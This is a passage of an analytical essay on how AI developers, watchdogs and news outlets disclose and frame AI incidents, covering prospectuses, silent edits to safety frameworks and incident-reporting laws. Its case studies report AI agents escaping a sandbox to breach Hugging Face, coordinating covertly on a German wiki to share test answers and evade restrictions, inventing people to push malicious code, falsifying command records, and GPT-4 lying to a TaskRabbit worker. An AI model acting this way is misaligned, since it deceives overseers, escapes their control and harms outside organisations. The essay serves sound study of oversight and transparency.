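But a less innocent explanation fits the evidence equally well. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. Some missing risks may have been cheap, and others may have been expensive ones that companies failed to disclose. Chincholikar and Chawla list other innocent possibilities, including that a company was only indirectly involved or that the incident was already public through another channel. Both teams explicitly decline to infer that any company broke the law. To go further, a researcher would need to link incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices, or obtain internal records of what executives expected an incident to cost.

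Allmendinger and colleagues would prefer a standard called double materiality, under which companies also disclose serious effects on other people, even if those effects never cost the company anything. One could object that regulators should collect this information separately, not through investor documents. Allmendinger and colleagues reply that under the EU AI Act serious incidents are reported to authorities and not to the public, whereas public disclosure gives companies an incentive to reduce risks. However, in their own examples, such as Meta's shutdown of face recognition on Facebook, companies changed course after pressure from courts, regulators or the press.

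*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed a smaller change, with the SEC keeping the investor's standard but specifying which AI incidents are material. Its examples include systematic model failures and errors that a company must remedy for many customers. With such a list, an incident missing from a filing would be better evidence of a failure to disclose than it is now. The SEC has so far declined to adopt rules specific to AI.

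### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, one of the developers missing from these studies, filed for a stock market listing in late October 2026 and now has a public prospectus. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which also competes in AI, had devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus to risks.

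The studies of filings give reason not to read much into that length, since companies can describe risks in detail without mentioning a single event. Much of the quoted wording about incidents is conditional. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safeguards, which "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it also warned that models could act against a user's intentions, for example by gaining access to other organisations' systems. That had already happened by then, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations.

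Risk sections describe what could happen, so conditional wording is normal in them. It becomes a problem if it suggests that something hasn't happened when it has. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the SEC has settled charges with Facebook and two other companies that had presented a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred. Anthropic's wording could therefore mislead investors in this way if the prospectus doesn't also mention the real events.

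Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic, in its IPO filing, cited "the recent cybersecurity incidents" as an example of the unintended results of giving AI autonomy. This presumably refers to the breaches by its own models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a different incident from the filing. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 targets, and the group succeeded in a few cases.

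These reports give a date, a perpetrator and a number of targets for the incident with an outside culprit, but mention the incidents caused by Anthropic's own models only in passing. If the prospectus has the same imbalance, its emphasis is selective and favours the company. But the imbalance may come from the reporters, who may have found the hacking group more interesting.

Readers also disagreed about how frank the prospectus was. CBS News emphasised its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and quoted a professor who said that this was no ordinary technology risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. CBS News was probably comparing the prospectus with those of most companies, next to which it is alarming, while thezvi, who has followed Anthropic closely, was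 probably comparing it with the company's other statements. Boston 25 News notes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI might be only six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. Now that the prospectus is public, a researcher could apply Supran and Oreskes' method to Anthropic by coding what it has told investors, officials and the public about the same risks.

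### Edits to safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are developers' policies on dangerous capabilities, and their earlier versions provide the fuller record. Each new version replaces the last, and few readers keep old copies, so most rely on the developer's own account of what changed.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps an independent log called the AI Policy Watchtower, which records announced and unannounced edits to AI companies' policy documents. This is useful because a developer can change a document without giving it a new version number. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found nine framework files that developers had replaced under the same label or at the same web address. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but two were material. In one, Meta deleted the words "match or" from its statement of which models the framework covered, apparently leaving out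 models that equalled a benchmark without exceeding it.

A log can show that developers make unannounced edits. Measuring what share of important changes they fail to announce also requires finding all the changes, deciding which ones matter, and checking each against the developer's account.

A dispute from May 2025 shows why that last step is difficult. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released a model at the third level without fully keeping this promise, and that the company's version history did not flag the change. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete updated its article to say that the same page linked to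 a redline, a copy of the policy with the edits marked, which discussed the change. Someone who read only the version history would therefore think Anthropic had not disclosed the change.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, quantified this kind of comparison. He collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. He split each framework into commitments, meaning statements that the developer will, may or intends to do something. A change to a commitment is material if it alters its scope, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

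Each material change then gets one of three labels, based only on what the developer published about the revision. A change is announced if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. There are two versions of the rate:

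- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

In Microsoft's February 2026 revision, for example, Zhu found 21 material changes. Microsoft had announced three, partly announced five and had not announced the other 13. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 18 out of 21, or 86%. The lenient rate, which counts only the 13 that were not announced at all, is 62%.

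Meta plainly announced a weakening when it wrote that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Microsoft partly announced one when it wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it would review its framework, but it did not say that reviews would now take place at least every 12 months instead of every six. OpenAI silently weakened its promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The new version has only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in any of the 12 items on its list of changes.

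For eight of the pairs, the developer gave some account of the changes but no redline. These pairs contained 392 material changes, with a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%. Developers therefore announced about a third of the changes fully, about a third partly, and slightly less than a third not at all.

Longer accounts of policy changes weren't reliably more complete. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent or only partly announced. Google DeepMind published 358 words about a smaller revision and had the lowest strict rate of the eight pairs, at 48%. Rates tended to be lower where developers had listed more separate items, though eight pairs are too few to establish a pattern. Zhu also checked one pair for which Anthropic had published a redline. The redline marked all five material changes, but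 with the two written summaries alone, two of the changes would have been silent or only partly announced.

xAI revised its framework four times without explaining any of the changes, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for it and excluded its 88 material changes from the 64% figure. If they counted as silent, the overall strict rate would be about 71%. A ranking of developers by this measure would need to handle such cases separately, or a company could avoid a bad score by not explaining its changes.

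The strict rate also depends on how finely one divides the documents. It fell to 49% when Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The higher figure is more useful to a reader who cares about one particular promise, while the lower one better describes how much of a document's revision a reader would notice.

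### Weakened and strengthened commitments

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it elsewhere. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so on its own it gives the impression that the frameworks are being steadily weakened. With the new commitments included, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. A count can't show whether the new commitments compensate for the lost ones, because a promise to publish a report and a promise to stop training a model each count as one.

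Zhu's most important finding is that developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The full breakdown, calculated from his counts, shows more clearly where the difference lies.

| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
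| Strengthened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
| Added | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |

Developers left weakened and strengthened commitments entirely unmentioned at almost the same rate, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). Among the changes they did mention, they were more likely to state plainly what had changed when a commitment was strengthened, and more likely to make only a general remark about its group when it was weakened. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the phrase "(e.g. 2x)" from a threshold for how much a model would have to speed up AI research, which left no number to test against. In its announcement, the company described the definitions of such thresholds as "sharpened".

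Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, in which specialised staff each see only part of what their organisation is doing. The people who write a list of changes may record the themes they had in mind and miss individual commitments that shifted as a result. This would explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why they are less clear about weakenings. The second is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders rules that differ from how it works in practice, and so has reason to advertise additions and stay quiet about what it loosens. Zhu thinks decoupling fits the pattern better, but he doesn't infer intent, since the writers may just be more enthusiastic about their new measures.

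The p-value of 0.022 overstates the statistical evidence for the difference. The test treats all the changes as independent, although one team may have written the account of dozens of them at once. Zhu warns that a similar test, which he uses to compare different forms of account, overstates precision. The difference appears in seven of the eight pairs, which is more reassuring. But several of those pairs contain only two or four strengthened commitments, so labelling one change differently could considerably alter a pair's result.

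### Who did the coding

Zhu wrote the rules, made the final decisions and knew what he expected to find. The only others to code the changes independently were language models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude. In one test, two models that had not done the original coding applied his rules to a sample of 50 commitments. Their answers closely matched his on whether a change was material and on its direction, but agreement on whether the developer had announced the change fell below the level researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

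Most of these disagreements were over whether to code an item as announced or partly announced, and the finding about weakenings depends on that distinction. The strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55% under the two models' labels and 58% under Zhu's, so the overall result did not depend much on who did the coding.

The lenient rate was much less stable than the strict rate during the study. It fell from 53% in an earlier round of coding to 30% after Zhu re-examined the rows where the models disagreed with him and relabeled many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because the strict formula counts both labels as silent. The strict rate is therefore the better single figure to quote, with an explanation that it includes changes the developer had mentioned vaguely.

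A model made by Anthropic, one of the developers, helped to assess all of them, which could also have biased the results. Anthropic's two revisions in the sample have a combined strict rate of 62%, close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Zhu has published the texts, the labels and the reasons for them, and the sample and instructions he gave the two models, so a human coder could repeat the test.

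## How watchdogs and campaign groups present incidents

Critics of developers also choose what to include and leave out. Campaign groups want donations and new laws, newspapers want readers, and a government evaluator has a reputation to protect. Anyone can check their accounts against a fuller record, just as researchers checked companies' filings and safety frameworks.

### Two rewordings of OpenAI's July announcement

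*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) collects reactions to OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face break-in. One came from Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do in cyberattacks. He rewrote the announcement in OpenAI's voice without the jargon, beginning, "Our AI model tried really hard to hack out of its sandbox". He wrote that the model was trying to find the answer to a test problem, and that it then found unknown software bugs that let it reach an OpenAI computer that was supposed to be off limits.

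Most of this fairly puts OpenAI's account into plain language. OpenAI had written that its models "spent a substantial amount of inference compute" looking for a way onto the internet, which few people outside the field would understand. "Tried really hard" suggests determination, but so does "hyperfocused", OpenAI's own description of the models.

Ladish also simplified in ways that changed the meaning. He described the sandbox as a computer with no internet access, but OpenAI had left a narrow channel for installing software, and the agents got out through it. His wording makes OpenAI's precautions sound stricter than they were. He also stated the agents' motive as a fact, whereas OpenAI had written "all evidence suggests". METR later found that their main motive was different, which supports Dubach's argument that plain English must preserve uncertainty.

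The two sentences Combs quotes don't mention that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattacks, or that the test prompted them to attempt advanced ones. Ladish may have covered this elsewhere in his post, since newspapers quote selectively. A reader who knows about the reduced refusals can ask whether the ordinary product would behave the same way.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute asked people to imagine, by comparison, a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilt into the surrounding community. He said nobody would "marvel at the engineering" and that people would instead demand transparency, accountability and stronger guardrails.

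The comparison keeps the facts that bear on responsibility. A company made the product, its container failed, outsiders bore the consequences, and the announcement partly advertised the product's strength. It leaves out the test, the reduced refusals and the agents' goal. It also implies that the neighbours were hurt, although the known harm was to Hugging Face's systems, credentials and data. A chemical has no goal, so the comparison can't convey that the model went looking for a way out, which Ladish emphasised. A reader who saw only one of the two accounts would probably want better control of models after Ladish's, or tighter rules for companies after Chaudhry's.

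The Future of Life Institute gave its own subscribers a different version. *The most urgent warning shot yet*, a newsletter for more than 60,000 people, called the event a loss of control and added, "Nobody asked it to". It is true that nobody asked the model to attack Hugging Face. But the newsletter mentioned neither the model's reduced refusals nor the instruction to attempt advanced attacks, so readers could easily think that the model had started hacking unprompted.

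The newsletter also stated that the model had hacked "several other companies". OpenAI's update of 28 July had reported only the use of exposed credentials for four accounts on outside services, with no evidence of a broader impact on the providers. The newsletter also blamed an unreleased model and left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, an omission that weakened the institute's own case. The newsletter did make one important point more clearly than OpenAI's post, that OpenAI had noticed nothing until after Hugging Face had reported the attack to the authorities.

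Chaudhry and David Kasten of Palisade also signed a letter that urged the Trump administration to investigate. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the effort, the letter cited a 2025 case in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. In its summary, the group specifies that this happened in a controlled test. Officials therefore seem to have received the kind of caveat that the newsletter left out. But a coalition wrote the letter, so the difference may not reflect the institute's policy.

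### The word "rogue"

Some critics disliked the campaigners' vocabulary as much as OpenAI's. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued most people can't tell whether a system is acting autonomously or responding to a faulty reward on a task humans assigned. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the framing moved the blame from the company to the model. If he is right, campaign groups that use this language to raise the alarm also give the developer an excuse.

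Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* made the opposite complaint, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. The columnist disclosed at the top that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so readers could take that into account.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, collected claims he considered hyperbolic. One commentator saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages, and a congressman wrote that they had "selected a leader". Higgins blames a willingness to repeat the industry's story about how powerful its agents are. He correctly notes that METR was not allowed to examine the safeguards. But he overcorrects when he writes that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" but following a logical path that nobody had blocked. METR's transcripts show that many of the agents knew the attack was outside their assignment.

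### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

A short version of an incident can leave out a lot, as an older story about GPT-4 shows. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes an experiment by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

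The Center's fuller account described much more human help than the popular story did. GPT-4 could only write text, so a researcher operated the websites for it, and a researcher had also suggested TaskRabbit. Readers of the popular story could easily conclude that GPT-4 had thought of hiring a person, found the website and carried out the plan alone. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in 2023 that this story made the model look far more independent than it had been.

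GPT-4 did write the lie itself, and nothing in the system card's version was false. But readers of the short version would probably think that hiring a worker was GPT-4's idea, while readers of the longer one would think it was a researcher's. One more sentence in the short version would have prevented this misunderstanding. OpenAI also reported in the same document that the Center had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own. That finding answers the question most readers of the story cared about, but it is much less interesting as an anecdote.

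### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported an incident in one of its own evaluations. According to its *Incident Report*, agents working on a cybersecurity challenge between 25 and 28 July 2026 acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused.

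AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. It also published the number of runs for the two models responsible, so readers can work out a rate for each.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

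The overall share of 8% is accurate, but it averages Mythos 5 with five models that showed none of this behaviour. A reader who wants to know about Mythos 5 needs its own figure, 21%. Even that is a poor forecast of how it would behave elsewhere, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that others had left for them. Most of the activity came from a single agent.

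News reports varied in how much of this they included. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gave the 122 runs near the top. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* and the short description in the AI Incident Database both give the 19 actions without the number of runs, so readers can't tell whether 19 is a lot. SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* included AISI's request for "caution and nuance" and an outside expert's warning that the case is not evidence of "production AI" roaming free.

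Headlines went further than their articles. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* and TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026) both used "rogue", a word AISI had avoided. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) covered both AISI's report and incidents that OpenAI disclosed the same day. "Escaped" fits OpenAI's cases, but AISI had stated that no model escaped its test environment, since AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. The article's browser-tab title correctly applies "escaping" only to OpenAI's models.

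The rest of Herald Business' headline claims that the agents pressed on "even after knowing they weren't in a sandbox". The agent did write that the site it was using was probably real. However, iTnews reports that the agent also seems to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise, and AISI could not be certain when it understood that it was acting in the real world. Later evidence supported the headline's alarm about severity, though not its claim about what the agents knew. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged in October that its model's behaviour had been severe.

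AISI was reporting on its own mistake, so its wording deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. The title of its account refers to "unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing". Willison (2026) wrote more bluntly that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI also called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", although three days passed between the start of the behaviour and the alert that stopped it.

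AISI was franker about the causes than OpenAI had been in July. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It was vaguer about the effects, mentioning in its post a "limited real-world effect" in contained circumstances and leaving the details to a technical report. Herald Business reports that the agents' malicious code ran in at least 53 repositories, the online folders where programmers keep their code.

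### Counting messages on a German wiki

Outsiders found the next large case. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, were searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. They discovered that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been using DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board to share test answers and discuss ways around their restrictions.

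The researchers published their counts, and reporters passed on different ones. Infobae, citing the researchers' study, gives 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. Reuters gives more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names over six weeks. These figures may all be correct, because an edit isn't a message and an agent can use more than one name. But a reader who saw two of them without the units might think one was wrong.

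Totals also don't show when the activity took place. In Willison's timeline, agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. That is nearly nine-tenths of the researchers' total, so most of the activity in the "six weeks" fell in a single week. A company could miss a short burst more easily than steady traffic, which matters for judging OpenAI. But activity fell to zero on 22 June, and Willison took this as a sign that OpenAI had shut the agents down, which would mean somebody there knew about them in June.

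The worst errors were in dates. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news and summarises them with AI. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the takeover to spring 2024, while another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates its start to May 2023. A third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the takeover with the attack on Hugging Face. The OECD labels the summaries as AI-generated and warns that they don't represent its official views. Still, a reader who trusted the spring 2024 date would think the public learned of the takeover more than two years later, when the real delay was about three months. Researchers who use incident databases to measure what companies disclose would carry such mistakes into their results.

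*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) accused OpenAI in its headline of having "stayed quiet about it for weeks". OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the company published no separate report. According to tbreak, OpenAI also disputed that the activity was a hacking attempt and said it couldn't respond meaningfully before reviewing the researchers' findings.

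OpenAI's complaint about the timing was reasonable. The researchers had given their report exclusively to Reuters, so they too told one audience before the others. They could defend this by arguing that the agents had stopped posting in July, so nobody was in danger, and that a company with advance notice might have published its own version first. But their choice meant that the earliest stories lacked an informed reply from OpenAI.

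Publishing the findings in full partly made up for this, because others could check and extend them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more sites. Fortune (2026) cautiously wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly" built the agents involved. Infobae reports that the European Commission confirmed OpenAI had sent it an incident report, which makes the attribution of the wiki case fairly safe.

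Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, was similarly careful. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that Transluce reported an attempt to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office on 25 September. Transluce said that the agents appeared to come from OpenAI and that the attempt had failed. OpenAI announced the same day that its agents had "interacted with" several US government websites in unexpected ways, and that it had found no evidence of a compromise. Transluce's account was hedged but still more informative than OpenAI's, because "interacted with" could mean anything from reading a page to attacking it.

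### Whether to tell everyone the same thing

Advocates disagree about how much to tailor their message to each audience. Many people who work on AI safety are most afraid that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone, but they could talk to a defence official about stolen models, a health minister about attacks on hospitals, and a parent about chatbots. The usual argument for tailoring is that listeners can act only on what falls within their responsibilities. Some advocates also doubt that talk of extinction persuades people, and the Seismic Foundation's message testing in 2025 reportedly found that it did worse than other framings.

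Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, attacked this habit in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They accused people in AI safety of privately wanting the race to build superhuman AI to stop but, to protect their influence, publicly supporting milder measures. They argued that officials who hear only the mild version conclude that no serious expert wants to stop. Anyone who calls for a halt then looks like an extremist, which makes it harder for the next person to speak up. Each advocate's caution therefore undermines the agreement that cautious advocates say they are waiting for. Leahy and Alfour thought the real motive was usually fear of awkwardness, and that strategy was an excuse.

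Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a different view the same month in *We're Not Ready*. He wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that he supported safety frameworks as a good compromise with people who disagreed. This answers the charge of lying, because his readers learn both what he wants and what he would settle for. It answers the rest of the complaint less well, because an official who remembers only the compromise will still think the experts are content with it.

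Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that advocates who mention extinction apologetically, or retreat to smaller worries, signal that the concern is embarrassing, and that listeners respond to that signal. He recommends presenting extinction as an obvious and sensible thing to worry about, and reports that officials took this better than his colleagues had expected.

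His evidence is mostly personal experience, which is weak because the officials he met had agreed to see him, and any who found him alarming may have been too polite to say so. Nobody compared his approach with a narrower one on similar officials. But the case for tailoring isn't strong either. In experiments with political messages, tailoring usually added little, and people disliked overhearing promises made to someone else.

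The two camps are partly arguing about different things, because an advocate can choose which true concern to raise without hiding the main one. Suppose a group that fears extinction asks a senator responsible for hospitals to fund protection for the hospitals against AI agents. If the group would support that spending for the hospitals' sake alone, it has only picked a topic that suits its listener. But suppose the group really wants a legal limit on how powerful AI models may become, and presents hospital security as the reason. The senator may reasonably respond with a bill that pays for better hospital software without limiting AI models. The group can't object without revealing its purpose, which would make the senator wonder what else it had withheld.

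Palisade and the Future of Life Institute are open, at least in public, about what they mainly fear. Palisade Research tells donors that it works on "civilization-scale risks", and the institute's newsletter mentions its 2023 call for a pause. Anyone who looked up Ladish or Chaudhry after reading their remarks on the July incident could learn this. A busy senator won't look, though, so an advocate at a meeting should state the main fear in a sentence at the start, and certainly if asked.

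Some listeners will discount everything a group says once it states its aim. That is a real disadvantage for the group, but those listeners have a good reason. People need to know what a speaker wants before they can judge claims they can't check, and a group that conceals its aim withholds that information. Listeners who find out later will probably trust the group little more than they would a liar, as happened to the palterers in the negotiation experiments.

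## Legal duties to report and not to mislead

The prospect of losing trust deters only speakers who think they will be caught. The law can add a fine or a lawsuit, but only if the speaker had a legal duty. Three kinds of duty matter after an AI incident. A reporting duty requires a company to tell a particular audience, such as a regulator. A truthfulness duty restricts what a company may say, even if it didn't have to speak. An equal-access duty requires a company that tells some people a fact to tell everyone.

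A company can meet one of these duties and still leave its audiences with different understandings of the same incident. For example, it might report everything to a regulator and lawfully tell the public nothing.

### Reporting duties in three states and the EU

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters guide to US law (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), explains that a developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing. Existing rules mostly apply only after a data breach, harm to consumers or an effect on investors. Some states have therefore written rules specifically for AI developers.

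California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

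- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

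A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

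New York and Illinois copied this definition but shortened the deadline. The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) with the laws of California and the EU.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
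| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after it has reason to believe so | Without undue delay |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

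When a reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. In California, a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered a critical incident until it has finished investigating. That argument would fail in New York and Illinois, where the period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If the Hugging Face break-in had met the definition and the period had started on 20 July, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI didn't publish its technical report until 26 August. Any regulator would therefore first have received something closer to the company's early posts, which didn't fully explain why the agents acted as they did.

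All three states let a developer amend its report if it learns more, but none requires it to. The reports can also be very short. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of these items covers earlier warning signs, such as those OpenAI missed before the break-in.

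The public will see little of these reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Secrecy may encourage developers to be frank with officials, but it also lowers the chance that somebody will compare the official version with the public one and notice a contradiction (p in the two-audience example).

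### The July intrusions under the state definitions

The Hugging Face break-in clearly falls outside most of the state definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Only the category for models that deceive their developers is seriously debatable.

OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions, used unauthorised message boards and, in some transcripts, falsified records of their commands. The test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so the law's exception for tests may not apply. However, METR found that the falsified records were small trials and that the agents were thinking about an automated scorer, not about people. It is also hard to show that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could counter that the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a route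 to catastrophe, and that about 700 agents had just carried one out together. Californian officials considered the incident below their threshold, and Fischer and Presta judged at the end of November that no AI breakout had yet clearly met the state definitions.

The definition is narrow partly because legislators amended the bill. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. This spared officials trivial reports, but it also excluded events that could warn early of worse ones. For example, an agent that escapes without doing damage may reveal the same faulty safeguard as one that kills somebody.

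The incident-reporting provisions of these laws also don't require a developer to tell the affected organisation anything. After the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. That is well beyond any of the state deadlines, but none would have applied because nobody was hurt. Even if one had, OpenAI would have owed its report to a state office in the US.

Other laws may apply if personal data is involved. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and that federal laws add duties in healthcare and finance. But according to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks by AI agents in 2026 didn't expose personal data.

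### The dispute over the EU duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. DLA Piper quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
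- infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but lawyers and commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta's doubts follow from the wording of the Act, since the attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. Hugging Face spent time and money replacing credentials and rebuilding servers, but it isn't obvious that this amounts to serious harm to property. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) also questions whether the Act required the report. Hennis writes for a company that sells AI compliance training.

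Fischer and Presta link to Herbosch's article to support their doubts, but the article's summary describes the incident as reportable and warns that future ones may not be. Even so, both positions imply that the Act could miss a serious break-in.

At least two arguments support a duty to report. First, the wording about fundamental rights could apply if the agents gained access to personal data in breach of EU privacy law, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Whether that happened depends on what was in the files they reached. Second, the European Commission says in its guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, although Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding.

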